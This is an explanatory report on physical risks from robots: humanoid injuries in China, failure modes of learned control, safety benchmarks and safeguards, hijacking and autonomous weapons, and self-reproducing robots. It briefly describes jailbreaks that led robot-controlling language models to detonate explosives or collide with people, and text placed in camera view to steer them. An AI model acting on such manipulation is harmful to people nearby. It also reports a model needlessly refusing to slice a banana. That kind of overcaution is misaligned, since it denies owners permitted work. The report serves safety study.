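News outlets and incident databases describe at least five cases in China between November 2025 and June 2026 in which a humanoid robot struck someone. Four happened in front of spectators and one during a test.

The worst injury was to a five-year-old girl who was visiting a science museum in Xiangyang with her kindergarten class on 12 November 2025. City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her at Hubei* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot moved forward and kicked her in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. Her family said a staff member was controlling the robot by remote, and the museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance. Yangcheng Evening News's (羊城晚报) *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026) reports that the robot was made by the Chinese company Unitree, that staff were rehearsing a show that had not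 yet opened, and that the parties had settled by late August 2026.

By contrast, the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) attributes the injury to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior". If the museum is right, a person caused it by making a mistake with a remote control. Researchers who count such entries as failures of autonomy will get the wrong total. The case also illustrates how slowly incidents come to light, because the press covered it nine months after the kick.

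In December 2025, a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that weighs about 35 kilograms, kicked an engineer during a test. Software controlled its joints, but the robot was copying a person's movements. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) mentions pain but no lasting injury.

The case that looks most like a machine fault happened at a shopping centre in Chengdu in February 2026. During a performance, a humanoid robot about 1.6 metres tall suddenly left its preset path, moved towards the crowd and knocked over an elderly person, who was bruised. China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊) reports the incident in *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026) but does not explain why the robot changed course.

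On 21 March, a humanoid robot dancing in Shaanxi province hit a boy in the face with its arm. Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robot’s Dance Demo In China Turns Chaotic* says the robot was probably a G1. The organisers had cordoned off the performance area, but the boy was standing close enough for the arm to reach him. The robot continued its programmed routine while its handlers tried to restrain it.

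The most widely shared case happened on 1 June 2026 at an amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang. A humanoid robot in a clown wig was performing martial arts when its spinning kick hit a young boy in the stomach. The Indian broadcaster NDTV, citing the newspaper Shanghai Daily, reported that the boy was not seriously hurt and that his mother complained about how slowly the staff reacted. China Newsweek reported that many children were watching from close by with no solid barrier.

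It is less clear who or what controlled the robot in Urumqi. *Incident 1536* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, states that the robot was probably a Unitree G1 and that nobody has established the exact cause of the kick. It lists remote-control systems among the technologies that may have been involved. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, describes shows of this kind as sequences of programmed moves. The two accounts are compatible, because an operator can use a remote to start a stored kick. Under either account, the robot did not decide to kick a child. It probably either could not detect a child within range or had no instruction to stop when it detected one.

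These cases can't be turned into a rate because nobody has published the number of shows, which is probably rising fast. China Newsweek cites an estimate that China's robot rental market was worth about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and a forecast that it would exceed 10 billion in 2026. A manager at one amusement park told the magazine that anyone who can afford a robot can go into the business. The manager also said that operators don't know what precautions are adequate because the industry has no common standard.

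### How far the records support "the risk is small"

For industrial arms, the records support the claim well, even if they missed many deaths. If Layne had found only one robot-related death in ten, the true figure would be about 16 a year, still 0.3 percent of US deaths at work. For driverless cars, the evidence on injuries is favourable where Waymo operates, but there is not yet enough evidence on deaths.

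For humanoids, the claim is closer to a guess. The reported injuries have been mostly minor, and none of these five people died, but a short period without deaths proves little. By a statistical rule of thumb, something that has not happened in *n* trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n* (with 95 percent confidence). Humanoids would need to run for about 435,000 robot-years without killing anyone to show that they kill no more often than the rough factory rate of one death a year per 145,000 robots, and they have run for far less than that.

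Even that calculation assumes that future humanoids will resemble today's. The robots in these five cases were mostly following a stored routine, a remote control or a person's movements, and the factory arms mostly repeated a fixed program. Robots that choose their own movements among untrained people are only starting to appear in large numbers. NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* reports that US sales of service robots for professional use rose by 48 percent in 2022, to 158,000 units, while the number of industrial robots in US factories grew by 10 percent. The fastest growth was therefore outside industrial robots, which have the longest safety record.

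## What new accidents can learned control cause?

Injuries from a programmed arm usually happen when someone gets in its way while it follows its program. Under learned control, a trained model produces the movements, so a robot can also injure someone by choosing the wrong action or by making a movement that worked only in simulation.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides robots into three generations. Robots from the 1950s to the 1970s repeated fixed motions and had no sensors to guide them. From the 1970s to the 2000s, robots could react to what they sensed, but only by if-then rules. Since the 2010s, some robots have used AI to plan, learn from experience and go beyond their original programming. If a first-generation arm moves between 40 positions, an engineer can run the whole sequence, measure the force at each one and know what the arm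 will do tomorrow.

Nobody can test a household robot in every situation it might meet, because its movements depend on what its cameras record. If a home varied in only 20 yes-or-no ways, such as whether a door is open or a toy is on the floor, there would be about a million combinations, and testing one a minute would take two years without a break. Real homes vary in far more ways, so engineers can test only a sample, and good behaviour in one scene does not guarantee good behaviour in a similar one.

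### A hot drink for a child

A parent might ask a household robot to take a mug of hot chocolate to a child's room. The robot has wheels, an arm and a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and the instruction into movements.

An accident may start when the model misreads a scene. If it mistakes an open mug for one with a lid, the robot may carry the mug too fast. Perlo and colleagues warn that these models can misidentify an object and then generate a plausible but unsafe plan around it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an error spreads from a misclassified object to flawed reasoning, an unsafe plan and a dangerous action. Each later step can make sense for the scene the model has assumed, so checking the steps one by one may not reveal the mistake.

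A driverless taxi in San Francisco had an accident of this kind, although it was not running a household model. Pulling over is usually the cautious choice, but according to Yang and colleagues, the car's software misclassified the situation, and the car dragged a pedestrian across the street by pulling over when it should have stayed still.

A robot that perceives the scene correctly may still have the wrong goal. If its training rewarded fast deliveries, nothing taught it to wait for the drink to cool. And if the parent meant the drink for the adult reading a bedtime story, the robot could make every movement correctly and still hand the mug to the wrong person.

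A robot with the right goal can still cause an accident if its model lacks common sense. The model may fail to connect facts that any adult would connect, such as a full mug, a wobbly stool and a toddler who grabs things. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table.

The movement itself may fail because the robot learned it in simulation. A simulated mug may be rigid and dry, while a real one is slippery and full of sloshing liquid. Researchers call this difference the reality gap. Engineers can narrow it by varying the simulated friction and weight, but they can vary only the things they think of. Northwestern's modular robots walked outdoors despite the gap, but they could stumble without hurting anyone. A robot that stumbles while carrying a hot drink could scald a child.

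Finally, the model may assign a bad plan a high probability of being right. A robot can be set to ask for help when that probability is low, but in this case it would not ask, and would set off upstairs with the mug as if the plan were good.

Most of the evidence about learned control comes from tests, and accident reports provide little evidence about how often any of this happens. Yang and colleagues mention a Unitree H1 humanoid that lost control and damaged equipment during a test in July 2025, but the reports they cite attribute it only to a malfunction. Perlo and colleagues cite reports of more industrial injuries after companies introduced AI-controlled robots, but the pace of work may also have changed, so the increase does not establish that a model's decisions caused the injuries.

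### What changes when a model gets a body

In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) use the term "embodiment gain" for the abilities a model acquires when someone connects it to sensors and motors. They argue that this also changes the model's risks, because false statements that were only misleading in a chat may become physically dangerous.

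The change also depends on the robot's body. A small arm may be too weak to lift a full kettle, so a model's poor judgement about boiling water has no effect. A stronger arm with the same model and instruction could spill boiling water on the floor. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns prospective users that the company has not tested its robot models on every make of robot. A developer that tests a model without a robot, or in only one, therefore learns little about the other machines that customers will build around it.

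### How well models recognise danger

The simplest way to test a model's judgement is to ask it questions. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) told four chatbots available in December 2023 that each controlled a robot with arms, then asked them to rate 31 harmful tasks as acceptable or unacceptable. A user might request such a task out of malice, but might also misspeak or not know that it is harmful.

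HuggingChat with Meta's Llama 2 accepted ten of the tasks, ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 accepted eight, Google's Gemini accepted three, and Microsoft's Copilot with GPT-4 accepted one. All four accepted taking away a disabled person's mobility aid without permission. Azeem and colleagues consider a system unsafe if it fails even once, much as engineers would ground a new aircraft if a critical part failed in an early test. The exact counts are less reliable than the overall result, because each chatbot rated each task for acceptability only once. The models are also nearly three years old, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

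*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASIMOV, a much larger test built at Google DeepMind. The researchers took ordinary images from robots and head-mounted cameras and used AI to add hazards, such as a small child beside the robot. They also turned injury reports from American hospitals into short scenarios. The test set has 2,273 instructions, and people labelled 1,140 of them. The model has to classify each instruction as undesirable or not, so guessing would score about 50 percent.

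Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, agreed with the human labels on 83.6 percent of instructions. On the hospital scenarios alone, it agreed on 89.7 percent and GPT-4 Turbo on 90.6 percent.

The researchers then added a "constitution", a set of written rules that the model reads before each question. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics raised agreement to 85.1 percent. The set with the best overall result has 128 rules and raised agreement to 87.7 percent, but at about 298,000 characters it is as long as a short novel, and reading it slows every decision. A two-line set reached 88.8 percent, but it did much worse when the researchers told the model to swap good and bad. Even these modest gains may overstate how much the rules help, because the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question.

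In a live video call, a model with a constitution correctly objected to an instruction to use a knife on a hand. It also objected to cutting a banana, on the grounds that a banana is fragile. Needless refusals like this don't injure anyone directly, but an owner whose robot refuses to slice fruit may look for a way to turn off its safety checks.

A follow-up, ASIMOV-2.0, uses newer models and harder questions. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues test whether models notice danger in videos and whether they respect the limits of a particular robot's body. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists 287 injury videos and 164 examples of a task about physical limits. Each picture in that task has markings for the objects that would violate the limit.

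Jindal and colleagues found that models did worse with images and video than with text, and that smaller or faster models usually did worse than large ones. This is a problem for robots, which need quick answers and may lose their connection to a data centre. *ARC* (2026), which proposes a compliance scheme for robots, reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all violated limits at least 30 percent of the time when they had to combine the limits of a robot's body with physics and camera images.

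Those three models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so 30 percent is probably out of date. Extra training in reasoning already improved the results in the 2025 study. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, published in July 2026, claims "significant gains" in following safety instructions and in a test about people nearby. Google is assessing its own product, but the claim fits the general pace of improvement in AI.

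Engineers expect far greater reliability from safety equipment. Jindal and colleagues name the standard IEC 61508 as a goal. For a safety function in continuous use, the second of its four levels allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Failures per hour and errors per question are different measures, but a model that misjudged even one hot drink in a hundred would fall far short of that level.

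All of the scores above come from question-answering tests in which no real robot moved. A model could correctly answer that a hot mug is dangerous and still produce an unsafe movement. A robot could also act safely despite a wrong answer, since other safeguards may catch the error.

Several benchmarks from 2026 come closer to the delivery of an actual mug:

- Google DeepMind's *Evals* describes ASIMOV-Agentic, which covers whether an AI agent in charge of a robot refuses unsafe tasks, stops when a person comes too close, and asks for help when an instruction is ambiguous. The agent also has to keep the vision-language-action model away from tasks it is unlikely to manage.
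- *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) contains 438 household cases, made with physical simulation and AI-generated video, in which a model has to spot an unsafe action as it happens.
- *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) covers vision-language-action models directly, in still and moving scenes and with people close by.
- *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) measures the gap between completing a task and completing it safely.

The last of these addresses a weakness in how researchers usually score robots. They count a robot as successful if it puts the hot chocolate on the bedside table, even if it swung the mug over a sleeping child's face on the way.

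### The main defences

Developers combine the model's judgement with other safeguards. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report on one of Google DeepMind's robot models, describes several layers of protection, from reasoning about safety before acting down to collision avoidance.

One of the oldest protections is a separate monitor for speed and distance. It measures the gap to the nearest person and slows or stops the robot when the gap gets too small. The gap must be at least the combined distance that the person and the robot travel before the robot stops. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot that is approaching at 1 metre per second, and the robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 to brake. The person covers 0.8 metres in that time and the robot 0.3, so the monitor has to act at 1.1 metres, plus a margin for sensor error.

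The monitor should be independent of the model, so that one misread image cannot make both fail. Google DeepMind says that its models can detect people who enter the robot's operating area and are designed to stop work when this happens, but that the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

A distance monitor has two drawbacks for the robot with the mug. The robot cannot hand anyone a drink from 1.1 metres away, so the monitor has to allow slow movement at close range. A hard stop can also spill the drink. Braking from 1 metre per second in 0.2 seconds tilts the liquid's surface by about 27 degrees, which raises it by about 2 centimetres at one side of a mug 8 centimetres wide. A mug filled to within about 2 centimetres of the rim would spill, so the emergency stop could cause the burn.

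A control barrier function restricts movement more gradually. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, call it a leading formal approach to enforcing safety limits in robotics. An engineer defines a safety margin $h$, which is positive or zero as long as the robot is safe. Software then adjusts any command that would violate the condition

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\alpha h$$

where $dh/dt$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant chosen by the engineer. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, and at zero it may not shrink at all.

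For example, let $h$ be the distance between robot and child minus half a metre, and let $\alpha$ be 1 per second. If the child is standing still and the robot is 1.5 metres away, $h$ is 1 metre and the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second. At 0.6 metres it may approach at only 0.1 metres per second, and at half a metre it has to stop approaching.

The mathematics guarantees that the robot will not cross the line, whatever movements the model outputs, but only if the distance readings are correct and the motors can respond as the calculation assumes. The guarantee also fails if the child runs at the robot faster than the robot can back away. Engineers can use the method only for dangers that can be expressed as a number and measured by the robot's sensors.

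Run-time checks on plans are meant to cover the dangers that are harder to measure. Before the robot acts, a second program reads the plan and can reject it. Sermanet and colleagues tested a second model on seven dangerous driving commands, including one to ignore a stop sign. Without special instructions, the model caught five. It caught all seven when they told it to reason step by step and reminded it that the situation was real. This is encouraging, but seven commands is a very small sample. They also propose a physically separate "safety brain" that would check every command, but they have not built it.

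*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) describes a much weaker checker, which uses a small language model trained on descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. If the calculated risk of a task is too high, a simulated arm moves to a safe position. The checker was right about 73 percent of the time, but it missed 419 of 1,285 problem cases, or about a third. Most of its risk score comes from the model's own estimate that an action is unsafe, so when the model confidently misjudges an unsafe action as safe, the score is low and the action goes ahead. The checker also reads only a written description of the task, so it can't tell from "take the mug upstairs" how hot the mug is.

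A checker also has to be fast. *HomeSafe-Bench* introduces a layered monitor called HD-Guard, which balanced speed and accuracy better than other methods in the paper's tests. The tests also showed serious bottlenecks in how current models detect danger.

Human takeover is the last defence. Qin and colleagues argue that an intervention only helps if it arrives in time, so their benchmark includes the delay between when a person is needed and when that person has control. Liquid that spills from a height of 0.8 metres reaches the floor in 0.4 seconds. A person's reaction time takes up more than half of that, and a remote operator also has to wait for the video signal, so takeover can't prevent a spill that has already begun. It works much better for slow decisions, such as whether to carry a steaming mug out of the kitchen, but the robot has to recognise that it should ask a person.

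### Can a simple safety layer contain an unpredictable model?

Someone who trusts conventional engineering might reply that the model's mistakes hardly matter, because a simple, certified layer between the model and the motors can enforce safe limits without anyone having to understand why the model's commands exceeded them.

This is a good answer for many injuries, because hitting and crushing depend on speed, force and position, which ordinary sensors measure well. A layer that keeps a light, stable robot slow near people and within contact-force limits would prevent most serious injuries from the robot's own movements, even if the model were badly wrong.

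A safety layer that limits only speed and force would not protect a child from a mug of hot chocolate. The robot can stay within those limits by rolling slowly into the room, holding out the mug gently and never touching anyone, and the child can still spill the scalding drink. The layer has no information about what is in the mug or who is reaching for it.

An engineer could add a temperature sensor to the gripper and forbid the robot to carry hot liquids near people. That would be a sensible fix for this one case, but the robot might still serve peanuts to someone with an allergy or put a soft toy on a hot stove. Sermanet and colleagues use both examples to illustrate common-sense rules that nobody can list in full. A rule against serving the peanuts works only if the robot can identify both the peanuts and the person with the allergy. In practice, this requires a learned model, which brings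 back the unpredictability that the simple layer was supposed to contain.

Limiting what the robot does is the more promising way to make the idea work. Azeem and colleagues suggest that if developers cannot prove a general-purpose model safe, they could validate robots for particular settings instead. A robot that carries only laundry and sealed containers presents far fewer hazards that a simple layer would miss. It would also be less useful, since people want a household robot largely because it can do many things. Plain hardware can also help. A holder that fits only cups with lids would prevent most spills even if the model was wrong about everything else to do with the drink, although a child could still take the lid off.

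## How can robots be misused to harm people?

Someone who wants to hurt people with a robot can use an unmodified robot, attach a weapon to one, take over someone else's, or build a weapon that picks its own targets. These methods differ mainly in who could prevent them. For example, a manufacturer can fix a security flaw but has little control over what a buyer attaches to a robot after the sale. A state that builds autonomous weapons is accountable only to other states.

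### Using a robot as it comes

A robot that can follow, push or grab someone can be used to assault them. The livestreamers whose humanoid the Cologne police seized in October 2026 needed no weapon. Using a robot mainly lets the attacker stay away from the victim. Anyone who intends serious injury can already get a knife or a car, and both are cheaper and more reliable than a humanoid.

Robots may be more useful for spying than security cameras or phones. A household robot carries cameras and microphones, and unlike a security camera it can move to whatever its user wants to see. A phone also records its owner's location, but its camera is usually covered because the phone is in a pocket or face down on a table. Perlo and colleagues warn that people inside a government or company could tap a robot's data streams, follow someone's movements around the clock and use what they learn to suppress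 dissent.

### Fitting a weapon

On 7 July 2016, a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas and then barricaded himself in a college building. After hours of negotiation, the police steered a bomb-disposal robot carrying an explosive charge up to him and detonated it. This was reportedly the first time police in the United States had killed someone with a robot. A grand jury declined to charge the officers, and many people would not call this misuse. The case still shows how easily a robot can be repurposed, since the police turned one designed to keep people away from bombs into a weapon in a single night.

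Small commercial drones have also been turned into weapons, on a much larger scale. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from hobby drones in Iraq in 2016 and 2017, and both armies in Ukraine have since adapted consumer models and hobby parts in huge numbers. By the end of April 2025, the UN's human rights monitors had counted at least 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones in that war. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) mentions Ukrainian civilians who describe drones "hunting" them as they shop or go to school, but notes that people still control these drones remotely. Under ISO's definition, many of them are therefore robotic devices and not robots. Although they have hardly any autonomy, these drones have caused far more deaths than the 41 robot-related ones that Layne found in 26 years of American workplace records.

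### Taking over someone else's robot

In May 2024, strangers took control of Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American homes. They shouted racist abuse through the speakers, and in one house they used the robot to chase the family's dog. A vacuum cleaner is too weak to do much physical harm, but its camera let the intruders see the rooms as it moved.

Stronger robots have had similar weaknesses. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several Unitree robots, including the G1 humanoid. It let someone within wireless range take complete control of a robot, which could then automatically compromise others nearby. Unitree soon said it had completed most of the repairs. This was a demonstration by researchers, and no injury from it is known.

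The flaw matters because an attacker who takes over other people's robots does not have to build, buy or ship any. The size of such an attack would depend on how many machines share the flaw and how quickly their owners install the fix.

An attacker can also trick the model that controls a robot without altering the robot's software. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding wordings that make the models comply, which is known as jailbreaking. Perlo and colleagues report that jailbreaking also works on robots controlled by such models, for tasks that include detonating explosives and deliberately colliding with people. In 2024, Alexander Robey, who co-wrote that paper, and other researchers tested a jailbreaking method on three such systems, including a four-legged Unitree robot, and it often succeeded on every attempt. The models they tested are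 now old, but no developer has claimed to have fully fixed the problem. Third parties may also be able to influence what the model does by placing text or objects in front of the robot's camera. Li and colleagues add that each new ability gives attackers another place to interfere.

An independent safety layer, such as one that keeps a robot slow near people, still enforces its limits when an attacker has manipulated only the robot's model. But an attacker who controls the whole computer can switch off any limits that run as software on it. This is a strong reason to put speed and force limits in separate hardware, even for a manufacturer that trusts its model completely.

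### Building an autonomous weapon

A lethal autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without a person approving the strike. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, when, or where. Many military drones are not lethal autonomous weapons because a person chooses the target. Some weapons that do meet the definition use no AI. For example, Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, circles until it detects a radar signal and then dives into the source.

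Weapons that select people as targets are more contentious, and there is no undisputed case of one killing anybody. The best-known possible case involves the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used it against retreating fighters in 2020, and that it could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drone had chosen a human target by itself, and the manufacturer said that an operator must approve each attack.

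Accounts of more recent wars also conflict. WGCU reported in November 2026 that people still control the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. But activists cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) say that drones able to strike independently have already been deployed in some instances. Both accounts could be right if they describe different drones. In some models, a person picks the target and software steers only the last stretch of the flight. A drone that picks the target itself could look identical from the outside, and its wreckage might not show which software mode was on.

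### What autonomy gives an attacker

Defenders can often stop a remote-controlled drone by jamming its radio link. An autonomous machine that needs no link is immune to this, and it emits no control signal that police could trace to an operator. Since 2024, many remote-controlled drones in Ukraine have also avoided jamming by trailing a thin glass fibre that carries the pilot's commands. But the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, and each drone still needs a pilot.

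Autonomy also reduces the skill an attacker needs. Flying a fast drone into a moving target takes weeks of practice, and a drone that steers itself makes most of that practice unnecessary.

The biggest change is how many machines one person can run. Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 was a military operation, not a crime, but it gives an idea of the labour a large drone attack takes. President Zelensky said it used 117 drones with a corresponding number of operators, after more than a year and a half of preparation. Few criminal groups could find a hundred trained pilots, and each additional accomplice might talk to the police.

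Suppose ten people have $50,000 and each machine costs $500 (these numbers are invented for illustration). They can attack with only as many machines as they can afford or control, whichever is fewer.

| | One operator per machine | One operator per fifty machines |
|---|---|---|
| Machines ten people can control | 10 | 500 |
| Machines they can afford | 100 | 100 |
| Size of the attack | 10 | 100 |

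Autonomy lets each person run fifty times as many machines, but this attack grows only tenfold, from 10 machines to 100, because the group runs out of money first. If defenders can stop 20 machines at once, they stop all of the smaller attack, but 80 machines from the larger one get through. The larger attack is also easier to notice beforehand, because the group has to buy, store and transport 100 machines, and autonomy makes none of this easier.

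Autonomous weapons are also less dependable. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, told WGCU that such a weapon may be unable to tell a soldier who is still fighting from one who is wounded or wants to surrender. Poor target recognition mostly restrains armies that respect the laws of war, which are the users least likely to commit an atrocity, because a terrorist group that wants to kill whoever is in a crowd doesn't need to distinguish between targets. Human rights groups fear a cruder kind of targeting, still hypothetical, in which someone programs a swarm to attack everyone who carries a poster or speaks a certain language.

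### The robot makers' pledge

Pictures of robot dogs with guns on their backs circulated widely in 2021 and 2022. The American company Ghost Robotics displayed one of these robots with a rifle at an army trade show in October 2021. In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree responded to such images with an open letter, as ProcessOnline's *Robotics companies call on policymakers not to allow weaponised robots* (2022) recounts.

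The signatories promised that "we will not weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, and that they would not help others to do so. According to Fortune (2022), they argued that armed robots raise new risks when the robots are easy for the public to buy and can reach places where people live and work. They also asked policymakers to prohibit misuse. The signatories said they did not object to existing technologies that states use for defence and law enforcement, and they promised to review customers' plans only "when possible".

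The pledge probably has some effect on its signatories, because breaking it would damage a company's reputation and perhaps lose it customers. But it has not kept guns off robot dogs, and Ghost Robotics never signed it. By December 2022, a Chinese company had produced a robot dog that carries a machine gun and can be dropped from a drone, according to Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022). In 2024, the American company Throwflame began selling the public a robot dog with a flamethrower.

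A maker's promise also cannot separate civilian from military robotics, because the same research serves both. Martina (2026), in *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs*, reports that the Chinese company Unitree based its most successful robot dogs on innovations that the US military had funded. Unitree's products are mostly civilian, but anyone with enough mechanical skill can add a weapon mount.

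Governments have also started to use trade rules. In July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission banned imports of new foreign-made humanoids on national security grounds (ABC 10 News San Diego, *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*, 2026). The ban addresses distrust of Chinese manufacturers but doesn't stop Americans from misusing American-made robots.

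From 29 December 2026, Chinese manufacturers need a licence to export certain legged robots with military uses, according to the Romanian article *China nu mai vrea ca unii dintre cei mai avansați roboți*. The criteria include a weight of at least 80 kilograms, a top speed of at least 20 kilometres per hour, and the ability to work in extreme heat or cold. Most two-legged humanoids are not directly affected, and many of Unitree's smaller models may also be exempt. The rule could slow purchases by foreign armies, but the small, cheap robots that criminals are most likely to buy will probably remain on sale.

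### The talks in Geneva

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member countries. It already restricts mines and incendiary weapons and bans blinding lasers. It has no protocol on autonomous weapons, but the general laws of war apply to them. These laws require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions.

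Supporters of a new treaty came to the convention's review conference in November 2026 with broad backing. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reads that resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. A committee chair from Peru proposed a slower schedule, ending in 2028.

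The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The member countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, and a group of government experts will report back in 2028. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) notes that the experts may still recommend a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", but the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

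The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites reports that Russia prevented formal negotiations all week and that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Diplomats said the UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France and Germany backed weaker wording, although WGCU had counted them among at least 50 countries in favour of a timetable for binding rules. Countries that develop these weapons have an obvious reason to avoid binding limits, and the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command only a month earlier.

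Voluntary commitments have not done much better. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding declaration affirming human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use* quotes the Dutch defence minister describing a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear accepting them while their adversaries do not.

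Willing countries could instead write a treaty outside the convention, as they did with the Ottawa Convention on landmines. The United States never ratified that treaty, but according to WGCU it gradually stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpile, so a treaty can influence countries that don't join. But members may leave under pressure. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice that they would leave the Ottawa Convention.

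### Do attackers need autonomy?

Sceptics of new rules have a good case. Murder, assault and stalking are already crimes, whether or not the attacker uses a robot. The proven deaths described here involved a person at the controls, so an attacker who can buy a remote-controlled drone has little reason to wait for a better one. Strict rules on autonomous robots would burden hospitals and warehouses but leave remote-controlled drones on sale. On this view, governments should concentrate on explosives, drone detection and fixing security flaws.

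This argument is convincing for attacks by one or two people on a few victims. It is weaker for large attacks, which are rare partly because they need many skilled and willing people. Criminal law works mainly by deterring people and catching them afterwards, and both are harder when a handful of people can launch a hundred machines that emit no traceable signal. Software also spreads more easily than explosives, because once someone has written a program that can reliably find and follow a person, others can easily copy it without the skill needed to write it. The UN human rights office has warned that, without a ban, autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations.

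Nobody has yet documented a criminal attack in which one person directed dozens of autonomous machines against people. The number of machines per operator in real attacks is worth tracking, because the sceptics' main argument will no longer hold if that number rises well above one outside regular armies.

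## Could robots ever endanger whole societies?

A single robot can hurt only the people near it, so it would take a very large number of robots to endanger a whole society. Researchers have described two ways to reach such numbers. Robots could build copies of themselves, or factories could build huge fleets that all obey one person or one AI system. Neither has happened, and both depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

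### What robots can already build

Self-reproducing machines make working copies of themselves from available parts or materials. Researchers at Cornell University demonstrated a simple form of self-reproduction in 2005 with Molecubes, motorised cubes about 10 centimetres wide whose two halves swivel against each other. A tower of four cubes bent over, picked up more cubes that people had set out for it, and stacked them into a second tower in about two and a half minutes. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues note in *Robot Evolution* (2021) that these robots could not evolve because every copy was identical to the original.

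The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, a British and Dutch collaboration in which Eiben took part, works on robots whose bodies and control software vary. Each robot has a "genotype", a digital specification of both. A program produces offspring by mixing the specifications of two robots or randomly changing that of one, and robots that perform well get more offspring. A 3D printer makes the body parts, and a robot arm fits them with processors, batteries, sensors and motors from a stock of components. By 2019 the project could assemble a robot without manual work. But the robots do not reproduce by themselves, because the printer and the arm build them.

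Robots built from Columbia University's Truss Links can add parts to their own bodies. *Robot metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2025) describes each link as a bar that weighs 280 grams, stretches from 28 to 43 centimetres and has a magnet at each end that sticks to other links. The title refers to growth in which a robot takes in only energy and more parts like its own, without help from outside machinery.

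In the main experiment, six links crawled together into a triangle and a three-pointed star, which then joined into a larger flat shape. This shape crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded into a pyramid. The pyramid picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster down a slope. In another test, the robot dropped a "dead" link and replaced it with one it found on the ground.

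In every physical experiment, a person at a keyboard controlled the links directly or started stored movements. Even so, folding the pyramid was hard. The team adjusted the course over 37 attempts, and after the last adjustment the operator succeeded on the sixth try. The researchers then ran 2,000 simulations in which the links moved at random for 20 minutes. The flat shape appeared in 44 percent of the runs, partly because of where the links started, but the pyramid never did. Wyder and colleagues still conclude that links acting at random could "grow" on their own, given more time. That may be true, but their simulations are also consistent with a chance of growth too small to matter.

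All of these systems start with finished components. Molecubes and Truss Links take in whole modules that people have built. Each Truss Link contains two purchased motors, a microcontroller, batteries and magnets, and its materials cost more than $200. Eiben and colleagues expect 3D printers to produce such components eventually, but when they wrote, no printer could make a complete working robot.

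For a robot to reproduce itself, assembling the parts is easier than making them. A robot that made its own motors would also need copper wire and magnets, and one that made its own chips would need a semiconductor plant. Northwestern's metamachines cannot do even the assembly, which people do by hand with bolts.

### How a shortage of parts stops the doubling

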